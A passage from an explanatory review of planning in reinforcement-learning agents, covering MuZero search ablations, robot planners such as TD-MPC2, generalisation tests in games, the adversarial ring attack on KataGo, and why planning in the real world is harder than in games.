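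The theorem also doesn't show that the agent uses its model to plan, as Richens and colleagues point out. An agent that looked up the best action for every goal and situation in an enormous table would satisfy the theorem. Someone could extract a model from that agent by offering it bets, even though it never plans. Evidence that an agent plans still has to come from experiments like those on the Sokoban network.

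Richens and colleagues conclude that if model-free training produces an agent that can pursue a wide range of long-term goals, the agent will also have learned a model of its environment, even if nobody designed one. They add that training such an agent must therefore be at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its environment. If the data are too few or the system is too unpredictable to learn such a model, an agent is not guaranteed to succeed at long-term goals it has not practised.

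## How much of the success in games is due to planning?

MuZero uses tree search to gather experience during training, to produce the improved policy that its network learns to match, and to choose moves after training. The published scores reflect all three uses as well as what the policy and value networks have learned, so we can't tell from them how much each contributed.

Hamrick and colleagues separated the effects of the three by switching them off in turn. They trained MuZero on eight tasks. Five were games: Ms. Pacman and Hero on Atari, Minipacman, Sokoban, and Go on a 9×9 board. In the other three, a simulated cheetah had to run, a humanoid had to stand up, and Acrobot, a double pendulum, had to swing up and balance. The complete agents solved 97% of Sokoban levels and won 72% of their Go games against Pachi, a program that plays like a strong amateur.

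### Switching off the search

The most restricted version looked only one step ahead when computing its learning targets and took every action directly from its policy. The other versions restored full search for one purpose after another. The scores below are scaled so that an untrained network gets 0 and complete MuZero gets 100.

| What the agent used full search for | Median score over eight tasks |
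|---|---|
| Nothing (one-step lookahead for targets) | 46.7 |
| Learning targets | 68.5 |
| Choosing moves in training | 66.7 |
| Both of these | 90.3 |
| Both, and choosing moves after training | 100 |

The two uses of planning in training together account for 43.6 of the 53.3 points between the weakest version and complete MuZero. The weakest version still plans one step ahead by comparing the predicted results of actions, so its score of 46.7 is not that of an agent without a model.

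The medians also hide large differences between tasks.

| Task | Targets only | Training moves only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 91.9 | 109.4 | 100.3 |
| Minipacman | 67.6 | 104.9 | 96.8 |
| Cheetah | 88.8 | 75.7 | 94.8 |
| Ms. Pacman | 46.0 | 57.7 | 92.5 |
| Sokoban | 69.4 | 0.0 | 88.1 |
| Humanoid | 77.3 | 86.2 | 87.7 |
| Go (9×9) | 48.8 | 34.5 | 55.5 |
| Acrobot | −0.1 | 27.7 | 32.6 |

In Sokoban, an agent that searched only to choose its moves during training learned nothing. In Acrobot, an agent that searched only to compute its training targets learned nothing, partly because its model was poor. That agent earned some reward when Hamrick and colleagues also trained the model to reconstruct what the agent observed.

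None of the agents in the last column searched after training. Six of them kept at least 87% of MuZero's score, while the Go agent kept just over half and the Acrobot agent kept a third. Even a small drop in score can matter. In Sokoban, removing search after training raised the share of unsolved levels from 3% to 15%.

### Short searches often suffice

Hamrick and colleagues tested how much lookahead the training needed by limiting the search to one, two, three or five steps while keeping the number of simulations the same. In most tasks the limit made little difference to the resulting policy's performance, and two steps gave reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go. Deeper search helped in Go, Sokoban, Acrobot and Ms. Pacman but hurt performance in Minipacman.

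This doesn't show that Go requires only two steps of foresight, because a learned value function can replace much of a deep search, as at the fork.

The searches could also be simple. In one version, the agent compared its options only for the first move of each simulation and then followed its policy, as in a plain rollout. This simplification had no detectable effect outside Go. The number of simulations mattered more. Running more of them generally produced a better policy, although too many did harm in several tasks. Two per move were enough to learn Ms. Pacman well.

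Schrittwieser and colleagues had found a similar result in Ms. Pacman. MuZero learned an effective policy with six simulations per move, too few to try each of the game's eight actions once, though it did much better with more. They also removed the search and replaced MuZero's training objective with Q-learning, a standard model-free method close to the halfway rule from the fork example. With the same network size and amount of training, this agent learned more slowly and reached a much lower final score. But Muesli later matched MuZero on Atari without a deep search, so at least part of that gap was due to Q-learning's weakness rather than the lack of search.

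### Giving a trained agent more time

If an agent depends on planning when it acts, it should improve with more time to plan. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero to play Go with searches of about a tenth of a second, then tested it with up to ten seconds per move. Its strength continued to rise with search time, and it kept pace with AlphaZero, which searched using the true rules.

MuZero was trained on Atari games with 50 simulations per search. In tests with different numbers of simulations, its average score rose slightly up to about 100, then levelled off and eventually dipped. It also played well with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy network alone. Schrittwieser and colleagues concluded that the policy had absorbed the benefits of search by the end of training.

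Hamrick and colleagues ran the same kind of test on their seven tasks other than Go. Agents that searched as usual scored 7.4 percentage points higher than agents that didn't search. With 625 simulations, at least twelve times the usual number, the median score was 4.7 points lower than with the usual number. More search improved scores slightly in Acrobot and Sokoban but lowered them in Minipacman.

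Errors in the learned model could have limited the benefit of search, so the team also let the agents search with the real simulator. More search then improved performance on most tasks, but the median gain over normal MuZero was only about 2 points. The score on Ms. Pacman more than doubled, although the simulator gave the agent an unfair advantage by revealing when the ghosts would stop being edible.

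Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, investigated why long searches work so well in Go. They trained MuZero agents with an extra network that turns hidden states back into pictures. In Go, the predicted boards stayed mostly correct for about ten steps and then blurred, yet a search with 400 simulations reaches an average depth of about 15 moves, three times the length of the model's training sequences. In the Atari games, small moving objects such as the ball in Breakout soon blurred or disappeared.

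Averaging in the tree search, which also helps AlphaZero, makes up for some of these errors. It largely cancelled them in Go, where they went in both directions, but didn't reduce them in Pong, where they tended to go the same way. More search made the agents stronger in Go and in Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game. It made no difference in Pong, which the agent had already mastered, and it lowered scores in Breakout and Ms. Pacman once it reached thousands of simulations.

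### What the search relies on

In Hamrick and colleagues' most dramatic result, performance collapsed when they replaced MuZero's tree search with breadth-first search, which examines every action at one depth before going deeper. Their version ignored the policy and picked the action with the highest estimated value. The collapse occurred with any amount of this search, even when the agent had the real simulator. In Sokoban, agents that used five simulations, enough to look at each of the five actions once, played much worse than agents that only followed their policy.

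The simulator was perfect, so the fault lay in the value function. It had learned mainly from positions that the policy reaches, and its estimates after unusual actions could be far off. Suppose one action is worth 0.8 and the other four are worth 0.3 each. If the value function rates just one of those four at 0.9, a planner that picks the highest estimate will choose it.

Planners for robot control have the same weakness. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) describes a mismatch between the experience a planner gathers and the policy and value function trained on it. *EfficientTDMPC* (2026) warns that a planner can exploit errors in its model or value network by finding action sequences that look better than they are. To counter this, it makes the planner's estimates more cautious.

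MuZero's learned model has this problem too. As described earlier, He and colleagues found that it misjudges policies unlike the ones that produced its data, and that the prior keeps the search where the model is more accurate. They also tested planning with random rollouts in place of the value network, so that any improvement over the policy had to come from the model. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, planning with enough simulations beat the policy alone, but by much less than planning with the true model did. In Breakout, it never beat the policy.

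With its value network, however, MuZero's search did substantially better than its policy throughout training in all three tasks. He et al. therefore speculate that the model may mainly help the network represent values and policies, more than it helps discover better plans. Evidence from a different kind of agent, which works out how a new task behaves from its recent experience, suggests the opposite. *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning* (2025) reports that such an agent did no better than model-free ones when it learned a model but didn't plan with it. Planning improved its performance significantly, though the gains levelled off once it compared about ten options.

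### Unseen mazes

People often expect planning to help most in unfamiliar situations, where learned habits fail. To test this, Hamrick and colleagues trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and then put them in new ones. Some of the new mazes were generated in the same way as the training mazes, and others had a different, hand-made layout.

Searching more with the learned model improved scores very slightly up to 125 simulations, after which they dropped sharply. Searching with the real simulator helped more, especially for agents that had trained on few mazes. But their scores levelled off far below those of agents trained directly on the test mazes, and began to fall at 3,125 simulations.

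These agents could predict the result of each move exactly but still played the new mazes poorly, because they couldn't evaluate the resulting positions well. Hamrick and colleagues conclude that planning won't make up for a policy and value function that don't generalise, and that if they do generalise, it is unclear whether the agent needs a model for generalisation. Minipacman is only one small game, but the argument applies to any planner that stops its search early and relies on learned values from there.

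### Planning as a teacher

So in most of these tasks, planning helped mainly during training. It found better actions, and the policy learned them well enough to do without planning afterwards. Research since 2025 supports this conclusion but shows that it depends on how the policy learns.

Much of that research uses TD-MPC2, an agent that controls simulated robots by planning a few steps ahead with a learned model and a value function. *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (Goh, Yang and Luan, 2026) tested it on 103 tasks in four collections, comparing the full planner with TD-MPC2's own policy and with a small network trained afterwards to copy the planner.

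| Collection | Full planner | Own policy | Copying network |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMControl (average return) | 820 | 560 | 623 |
| Meta-World (% success) | 84 | 82 | 87 |
| MyoSuite (% success) | 40 | 18 | 35 |
| ManiSkill2 (% success) | 65 | 48 | 19 |

The ManiSkill2 figures are very uncertain because results varied so much between tasks, but the gap in DMControl is clear. Without planning, TD-MPC2 loses almost a third of its DMControl score, which seems hard to reconcile with the 7.4 points that Hamrick and colleagues found.

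This may be because TD-MPC2's policy never copies the planner. It learns from the value function by a model-free method, whereas MuZero's policy learns directly from the search. *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that TD-MPC2's policy performed about as well as its planner at making a simple two-legged body run, but far worse with a humanoid and a dog. Training the policy to imitate the planner throughout learning made it perform nearly as well as the planner, even on the hardest tasks. A large benefit from planning at the moment of acting can therefore be due to a poorly trained policy rather than a task that needs planning.

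The planner also benefits from a better-trained policy. On the seven hardest tasks, Wang and colleagues' agent reached a high score in 90,000 steps on average, against 360,000 for TD-MPC2. The improvement came from learning a value function for the better policy, which gave the planner more accurate estimates of the rewards beyond its short horizon. Using the policy only to suggest actions to the planner didn't help.

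The network that Goh and colleagues trained to copy the planner did worse in DMControl because it had learned only from situations that the planner reached, and it couldn't recover once it strayed from them. They therefore used the copy in familiar situations and the planner in unfamiliar ones. At one setting, this combination matched the full planner's score in DMControl in less than half the time per step. When the researchers disturbed the simulations, the combined system kept 95% of the planner's score. Average scores may therefore understate the value of planning while acting, because it helps mainly in situations that training did not prepare the policy for.

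For some games, even the teacher may be replaceable. Ota, Osa and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 9×9 Go, Hex, Othello and small versions of chess and shogi without any search. Their network estimates the value Q of every move directly, and the agent updates its policy π with a formula:

new π(a) ∝ exp( (Q(a) + β log π(a)) / (α + β) )

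A large β keeps the new policy close to the old one, and a large α keeps it from settling on one move too soon. In the earlier example, moves A and B had probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and values of 0.1 and 0.5. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.4, the formula raises the probability of B from 0.3 to 0.53, close to the 0.6 that five simulations of tree search produced. But the network has to estimate the values accurately without looking ahead.

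Ota and colleagues' agents learned up to four times as efficiently as existing methods, including ones that use search. This result concerns training efficiency on small boards, so it does not show whether an agent could reach AlphaZero's strength at full-size Go this way.

### What follows for the argument from games

These experiments leave the existence proof standing, because MuZero's median score fell by about half when it lost full search.

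These findings weaken the case that the four DeepMind programs show deep lookahead spreading from board games like Go to visually complex worlds like Atari. In most of the Atari and control tasks that researchers have examined, the policy learned nearly everything it needed from short searches. High scores on such benchmarks are good evidence that planning can improve training, but poor evidence that an agent can work through a long chain of consequences when choosing an action. Hamrick and colleagues warn that many popular test environments, perhaps even Sokoban, may not fully test sophisticated reasoning.

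The difference between planning during training and planning when acting matters for harder domains, because a policy can learn a planner's choices only for the kinds of situation that come up in training. Where training experience is scarce or every case is new, the agent must rely more on planning when it acts, and there is less evidence outside board games that this works.

Defenders of the argument can reply that search when acting does help in Go and Acrobot, and that difficult real tasks may be more like Go than Ms. Pacman. Hamrick and colleagues' Go agent won 72% of its games against Pachi with search after training, but only 40% without it. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) describes a "stark gap" between AlphaGo's raw network and the same network with search. In Ruoss and colleagues' chess tournament, search added 440 rating points to Leela Chess Zero's value network.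 Schrittwieser and colleagues found that longer searches kept their large advantage in Go throughout MuZero's training, presumably because Go has far too many positions for a policy to learn the right move in each.

This is a strong reply on the need for planning. But Go suits planning unusually well, because the whole position is visible and a learned model can stay accurate for many moves. Acrobot is more interesting because it is a physical control task in which MuZero had to learn the model and still gained a great deal from planning as it acted. However, it is a single, very simple machine. For search to help in a harder domain, the policy must leave room for improvement, which seems likely. The agent's model and values must also be accurate in situations it has rarely or never met, which is where MuZero's were weakest.

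## Do trained agents cope with changed games and new tasks?

Agents usually cope with new layouts of a game if they were trained on enough different ones. They do worse when the goal changes, and agents trained on only one game can fail even after a change that makes the game easier. The best results in unfamiliar games come from agents that were trained in many worlds or built on a large pretrained model. Most of the controlled experiments date from 2021 to 2024 and predate the newest of these agents.

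### New layouts

Planning helped MuZero little in the unseen mazes of Minipacman, but Minipacman is only one small game. In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) ran a broader test on Procgen, 16 Atari-like games that generate their own maps, terrain and backgrounds. Each agent trained on 500 levels of a game for 30 million frames and then played levels it had never seen. The team compared MuZero Reanalyze with a Q-learning agent that had the same network design but no model or search. They scaled scores so that 0 is the lowest possible in a game and 1 the highest.

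| Agent | Average score on new levels |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.36 |
| Q-learning that also learns a model | 0.45 |
| MuZero | 0.50 |
| MuZero that also reconstructs images | 0.57 |
| MuZero that also predicts its future hidden states | 0.64 |

The agent in the second row learned a model like MuZero's but didn't plan with it. Learning to predict still improved its play, probably because it gave the network a better representation of the game. On new layouts, learning the model accounts for 0.09 of the 0.14 gap between Q-learning and MuZero, and planning accounts for the other 0.05.

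The last two rows are evidence against pure value equivalence in varied worlds. In the game Chaser, standard MuZero's hidden state recorded the character's current position exactly, but the states it predicted for later steps did not record the position reliably. In a version that also learned to reconstruct images, the predicted states stayed accurate for several steps. Rewards alone may be too weak a signal to teach a model even the things that affect reward. The extra training made almost no difference with 10 practice levels but a large one with 100 or more.

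### New goals

The same team tested whether agents could generalise to new tasks in Meta-World, a set of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as picking up or pushing an object. Agents practised on 10 or 45 of the tasks and then tried others. The team measured their success on the new tasks straight away and again after 10 million frames of practice on them.

| Practice tasks | Test | Q-learning | MuZero |
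|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | The practice tasks | 85.2% | 97.6% |
| 10 | New tasks, straight away | 6.8% | 26.5% |
| 10 | New tasks, after more practice | 80.1% | 94.1% |
| 45 | The practice tasks | 55.9% | 77.2% |
| 45 | New tasks, straight away | 10.8% | 17.7% |
| 45 | New tasks, after more practice | 78.1% | 76.7% |

MuZero did better than Q-learning on new tasks before practising them, but it still failed most of the time. When the agents had trained on 45 tasks, MuZero's lead disappeared once both had practised the new ones. Reconstructing images, which had helped in Procgen, did not consistently help here. Both agents learned the new tasks faster than agents starting from scratch, but Anand and colleagues call the transfer weak.

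This is disappointing, because a model ought to help most when the goal changes. The team suggest several reasons. MuZero's model may be inaccurate in situations that rarely arose in the old tasks, and it may overemphasise whatever mattered for the old rewards. MuZero also receives only the last 15 frames, which give it little evidence about which task it faces. Finally, even an agent with a perfect model of how the arm moves still has to discover what now earns a reward. If that is the main obstacle, better planning won't remove it.

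### Exploring before there is a goal

An agent can avoid a bias towards old tasks by learning its model before it is given any task. In *Investigating the role of model-based learning in exploration and transfer*, Walker, Vértes and colleagues (2023) let agents explore without a task reward and then trained them with one.

The team gave the agents a curiosity reward to encourage them to explore. A fixed network with random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers, and the agent learns to predict those numbers. Its predictions are poor for observations unlike those it has seen before, so a reward equal to the prediction error encourages it to visit new places.

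Either phase could be model-based, using a version of MuZero, or model-free, using Q-learning with a matching network. The team compared all four combinations in Crafter, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. Each episode has a new world and 22 possible achievements, such as gathering a resource or making a tool. The agents explored for 150 million steps and then practised for one million. The score in the table combines the success rates for all 22 achievements and favours the difficult ones, while the reward is mostly the number of achievements per episode.

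| Exploration | Practice | Score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based | Model-based | 16.4 | 12.7 |
| Model-based | Model-free | 8.8 | 5.0 |
| Model-free | Model-based | 6.2 | 9.3 |
| Model-free | Model-free | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| None | Model-based | 4.4 | 8.5 |

The large benefit appeared only when both exploration and practice were model-based. A Q-learning agent doesn't use a model of the world, so it discarded the one that MuZero had learned while exploring. When the order was reversed, MuZero had to learn its model from scratch during practice.

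The team then reset parts of the best agent between the phases. Resetting the model lowered the agent's performance, and resetting the policy as well lowered it further. Resetting the value estimates made no visible difference, which makes sense because they predicted future curiosity rewards, not achievements.

The gain was small relative to the amount of exploration. DreamerV3 scored 14.5 after the same million steps of practice without an exploration phase, and human experts scored 50.5.

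How much the agents benefited also depended on what changed between the phases. In RoboDesk, a simulated desk with a robot arm, the objects stayed the same and only the reward was new. Agents that explored first learned faster than agents that started from scratch, especially on harder tasks such as lifting a ball, but ended up no better. In Meta-World, the new tasks involved unfamiliar objects, and the fully model-based agent had a small lead for only the first 20 million of about 85 million frames. Model-free exploration seemed to make later learning worse.

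Walker and colleagues suspect the new objects explain the difference. In RoboDesk, everything the model had learned about the desk stayed true when the reward changed, whereas in Meta-World only its knowledge of the arm stayed useful, and that may not have been enough. Crafter changed its map in every episode but kept the same rules and materials. The team think exploring so many maps is partly why agents gained more there than in RoboDesk, where the setting hardly varied.

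### Easier games that agents fail

An agent that has learned how a game works should also be able to play a simpler version. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested this by altering the memory of Atari games as the games ran, creating more than 200 variations, most of them simplifications. In Freeway, for example, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, one variation stops all the cars.

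About 130 people each practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played both the original and a variation. They scored higher on the variation in 13 of the games, slightly lower in Bank Heist and clearly lower in Ms. Pacman. IMPALA, the most robust standard agent, had trained on each original game for 200 million frames, but its performance fell by more than half on the variation in 10 of the 15 games.

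In Pong, for example, the computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle up and down with the ball, so the paddle's position is a good guide to where the ball is. Agents learned to rely on the opponent's paddle, and their scores dropped when the researchers made the paddle stand still after each shot. This reliance would have been hard to spot in ordinary games, where it works very well.

The team picked the 15 games partly because the agents did poorly in them, so these results overstate how fragile the agents are in general. Across a wider set of variations, IMPALA scored above expert humans on average. The standard agents were all model-free, so the experiment didn't test whether planning would help. Planning might not have helped in Pong, since a model learned only from ordinary games would probably predict that the opponent keeps following the ball.

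### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

A Go program that searches with the true rules has a correct model of the game, but its value function can still be wrong. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) showed how badly wrong in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, where they attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns and searches much like AlphaZero.

The team trained a second program, the adversary, to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. When the adversary searched, it used KataGo's policy network to predict KataGo's replies. Its training took about 14% as much computing as KataGo's. It won 97% of its games against KataGo running 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs.

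The adversary wins by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses just one move before the capture. This is probably because KataGo's value network learned from self-play games that seldom tested such rings, so it never learned when they were in danger.

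More search helped KataGo, but the adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo ran ten million simulations per move, which can take over an hour on a powerful home computer. The search averages the network's estimates across positions, and averaging can't cancel errors that all go the same way. If the network gives KataGo a 99% chance of winning in every position where the ring is certain to be captured but still on the board, the average over a thousand such positions is also 99%. The search has to reach the capture itself to correct the estimate.

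One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would normally leave him no hope of winning.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, and all of them failed:

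- KataGo's developer had added positions containing the trick to its training. A new adversary still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 simulations per move, using a larger ring.
- The team alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. A fresh adversary then won 81% of games against the result at 512 simulations per move, with less than 5% as much computing as the defended program had used.
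- They replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer. The ring attack beat that program too.

The transformer's failure suggests that the weakness comes from self-play, not the type of network. A program that plays only against a copy of itself faces an opponent with the same blind spots, so it has little incentive to explore positions that both of them misjudge. To a human, the rings in the different attacks look much alike and are about equally easy to defend against, but the program had learned to handle particular rings without learning the general idea.

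A learned value function can therefore be very accurate on average and badly wrong in positions that training rarely reaches, even when the rules never change. Such positions seldom arise by chance, so the flaw matters most where someone has a motive to look for it. Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited it before, although players had used KataGo since 2019.

### Practice on billions of tasks

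DeepMind tried to prevent such narrow learning by making the training tasks far more varied. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) describes an agent called AdA, trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world. Each task has its own terrain, goal and rules. One rule might be that when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both disappear and a purple cube appears. Some rules are hidden, so the agent has to discover them by experiment.

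AdA gets several attempts at a task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. It keeps its memory when the world resets between attempts, so training rewards it for using early attempts to gather information. When the team tests it on a new task, its network's weights stay fixed, so everything it learns about the task is in its memory. This approach is called meta-reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning teaches the agent how to learn.

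AdA's score rose with more attempts on over 80% of 1,000 new tasks. The team also gave AdA and human players 30 hand-designed tasks, and both improved over a similar number of attempts. On one task, AdA tried different combinations of objects, sometimes reaching a dead end, and then repeated the successful combination more efficiently.

More varied training helped agents handle new tasks. An agent trained on tasks from a pool of 25 billion did better on new ones than the same agent trained on tasks from a pool of 200 million. Choosing training tasks at the edge of AdA's ability also worked much better than choosing them at random.

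AdA learned with Muesli, which uses a learned model during training but runs no deep search when it acts. AdA's experiments look like planning in the behavioural sense, but they didn't require a built-in planner. AdA failed a task that people could solve, in which it had to use one object as a tool to move another. This situation almost never occurs in its training world. The new tasks came from that same world, with the same kinds of objects and rules. AdA is therefore impressive evidence that an agent can learn to adapt quickly within a very large family of tasks, but not that it could adapt outside that family.

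### SIMA 2 in games it had never played

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes a more recent agent, from Google DeepMind, that has transferred from one commercial game to another. It takes only the screen as input and acts through a keyboard and mouse, as a person would. Earlier game-playing agents mostly started from random weights, but SIMA 2 started from Gemini, Google's large language model, which also handles images.

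The team first trained SIMA 2 to imitate recorded human play and examples of written reasoning and dialogue. It then practised by reinforcement learning on tasks where a program could check whether it had succeeded. Both stages used ten environments, including the commercial games No Man's Sky and Valheim. In these environments, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1 and came close to experienced human players.

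The team then tested SIMA 2 in two games left out of this training. In Minecraft, it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, such as mining coal and fighting zombies, compared with two for SIMA 1. It also beat SIMA 1 in ASKA, a game about building a Viking village. People who had never played either game succeeded on their first attempts at about 19% of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample from ASKA. The team say SIMA 2 is approaching that level, but they found that people stop being beginners after two or three tasks, so matching their first attempts is a modest standard.

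This is much better evidence that a skill can transfer than anything from AlphaZero or MuZero. SIMA 2 seems to need both Gemini's general knowledge and the game training. Gemini without the game training succeeded at no more than 7% of tasks, even in the environments SIMA 2 was trained in. SIMA 1 was trained in nearly all the same environments but lacked Gemini's general knowledge, and it could do almost nothing in Minecraft. The result is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning in particular, since most of the game data came from recorded human play. Gemini's training data also probably included a great deal about Minecraft, though less about ASKA, which came out in 2024.

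It also provides less evidence about long plans, because most of the tasks are short, and some have a time limit of three seconds. SIMA 2 can split an instruction into steps, such as going upstairs, turning left into a room and fetching a headset. In a longer test, it got through the first 15 to 20 minutes of an unfamiliar adventure game, The Gunk, but a person gave it instructions along the way.

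SIMA 2 can also improve in a new game without human demonstrations. In ASKA, one Gemini model proposed tasks, and another watched videos of SIMA 2's attempts and scored them from 0 to 100. SIMA 2 then trained on its own scored attempts. On a fixed set of tasks, its scores rose over several rounds until they passed 50, the threshold for success, and some exceeded those of human players. This is an example, in a game, of the kind of flexible reward that Silver and Sutton propose for the real world. The method depends on a model that can score success accurately and on a game where failed attempts do no harm.

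The supply of practice worlds is also growing. The SIMA Team had SIMA 2 navigate realistic landscapes and streets generated by Genie 3, a model that produces explorable worlds from a description or an image. In October 2026, *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) introduced a successor that adds sound, more advanced physics and natural human movement. Agents could practise in far more kinds of places with these models, but they would also learn any mistakes in the generated physics.

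### Learning the rules instead

AdA and SIMA 2 store what they learn in the weights and memory of a large network. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes EMPA, an agent that instead writes an explicit theory of each game as a short program. The program lists the kinds of object, how each moves, what happens when two kinds touch, and how the player wins or loses.

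EMPA looks for the theory that best explains what it has seen, using Bayes' rule:

probability of a theory, given the evidence ∝ probability of the evidence, given the theory × prior probability of the theory

If EMPA has no information about what red blocks do, it plans a route to touch one and find out. If touching it loses the game, EMPA assigns zero probability to every theory in which red blocks are harmless and avoids them from then on. DDQN, the model-free agent in the study, typically touched deadly objects hundreds or thousands of times before it learned to avoid them.

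EMPA uses its most probable theory to simulate possible futures and searches them for a way to win. It also breaks goals into subgoals, such as fetching a key before going to a door. The theory describes kinds of objects rather than places on a map, so it still applies on a new level. In a game about catching butterflies, EMPA won all five levels within 1,000 steps. DDQN won the first four in as few as 20,000 steps, but a small change in the shape of the obstacles kept it from winning the fifth within a million steps.

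The team compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple games. They measured learning efficiency by how many levels a player completed and how few steps it took. EMPA was within a factor of ten of the human average in 79 games, sometimes better and sometimes worse, whereas DDQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people in 67 games. When the team replaced EMPA's planned experiments with random exploration, or removed the subgoals from its planning, EMPA did not win a single level in many of the games.

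DDQN was already an old method in 2021, so the size of the gap is mainly of historical interest, but EMPA's speed still shows how much an agent can gain from the right assumptions about a new game. AdA learned its assumptions from billions of tasks, and SIMA 2 got many of its assumptions from Gemini. EMPA's came from its designers, who gave it a list of the objects on the screen and the language the games' rules were written in. In that language, objects affect each other only when they touch, apart from simple chasing and fleeing. EMPA therefore could never learn the rule for a bomb that destroys things at a distance, even after seeing many explosions.

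## What makes real-world tasks harder to plan in than games?

Games share many of the difficulties of real-world planning. The number of possible plans grows very quickly, predictions go wrong, and a planner can exploit flaws in its own model. Game-playing agents cope because they can practise easily and have a clear score that measures how well they are doing. Recent experiments with robot models suggest that lacking a good score can limit a planner even when its predictions are perfect.

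### The number of possible plans

A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves. With 35 options at each of 10 steps, there are 35¹⁰, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁵, possible sequences. A computer that checked a billion sequences per second would need about a month to check them all, and more than a century if there were 12 steps.

A policy that narrows the options to three at each step leaves only 59,049 sequences, which the same computer could check in a fraction of a millisecond. AlphaZero's prior narrows its search in a similar way. But the policy can leave out the right action. If its three suggestions include the best action 95% of the time, the best ten-step plan will be among the remaining sequences only about 60% of the time.

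A robot's actions are continuous, so it can't list them all, and most random sequences of movements achieve nothing. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *World-Value-Action Model* that the share of sequences that are even roughly feasible shrinks exponentially as the sequences get longer. They call a sequence feasible if it obeys physics, fits the scene and makes sense for the task. For example, if half of all random movements at each step keep a cup in a robot's grip, the robot would hold the cup throughout about one in 1,000 sequences of ten steps, and about one in 34 billion sequences of 35 steps.

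They solve this by sampling from a network that has learned to generate plausible sequences. They prove that its advantage over random sampling grows exponentially with the horizon, as long as most of what it generates is feasible. This condition is hard to meet because the network has to stay reliable over long sequences. Feasible plans can also be poor, so the planner still has to compare them and refine its search over several rounds.

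A large search is therefore manageable when an agent has enough experience to pick out the actions worth considering. It is a more serious obstacle in unfamiliar situations, where the agent's selection of actions is least reliable.

### Errors that add up

Most learned models predict one step at a time and use each prediction as the starting point for the next. If a model is right 98% of the time at each step, it gets 35 steps in a row right only 49% of the time (0.98³⁵). At 99.8% per step, the figure is 93%.

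This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, which may be too optimistic. After one mistake, the model predicts from a situation that may never occur in reality, so further mistakes become more likely. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* notes that the problem is especially serious when a robot touches things, because a tiny error in the timing of a contact can determine whether it grips an object or knocks it over.

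In another way, the calculation is too pessimistic, because it treats every mistake as fatal. A robot can use model predictive control, replanning after every action as PlaNet does, so its predictions only have to be good enough to pick a sensible next action. Developers also keep rollouts short, or train several models and distrust plans on which the models disagree. The *Roadmap* considers such measures useful but says that none eliminates the problem.

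Shorter rollouts also have a drawback. A planner that looks only five steps ahead needs some other way to judge whether the situation it reaches is a good one.

### How search finds a model's mistakes

A planner compares many candidate plans and keeps those with the best predicted results. Some of them are good, but others look good only because the model is wrong about them. The longer the planner searches, the more of these misjudged plans it can find. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) points out that this can happen even with an accurate model, because an agent may head for the few states where the model makes mistakes.

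*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measured this effect by running a planner's current plan in a simulator after every round of search. In one task, an agent had to go through a door to reach the place shown in a goal image. The planner refined its plans with the cross-entropy method, as PlaNet does. Its plans solved 56% of the problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the results predicted by the model kept improving.

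The planner had found good plans and then replaced them with bad ones that scored higher under the model. After 30 rounds, its final plans failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. In seven, the final plans failed on between 14% and 68% of the problems that earlier plans had solved. In the other six, they failed on 8% or less. The predicted results were barely better than chance at distinguishing plans that failed from plans that worked.

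Their remedy is a small extra network that estimates the total movement needed to get from each predicted state to the next. If this estimate doesn't match the planned actions, the plan gets a worse score. With this check, success after 30 rounds rose from 39% to 76%, and planning took at most 3.1% longer across the models tested. The faults that the planner had exploited in this task came from position labels in the training data that didn't match the images. Correcting the labels and retraining the model raised success to 82%.

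Another remedy is to train the model on the planner's mistakes. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) proposes running the planner's action sequences, recording what happens and adding the results to the training data. MuZero gets this kind of correction during normal training, because when its search overrates a move, it plays the move, loses and learns from the result. To get the same correction, a robot would have to make its mistakes with real objects.

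### When better predictions don't help

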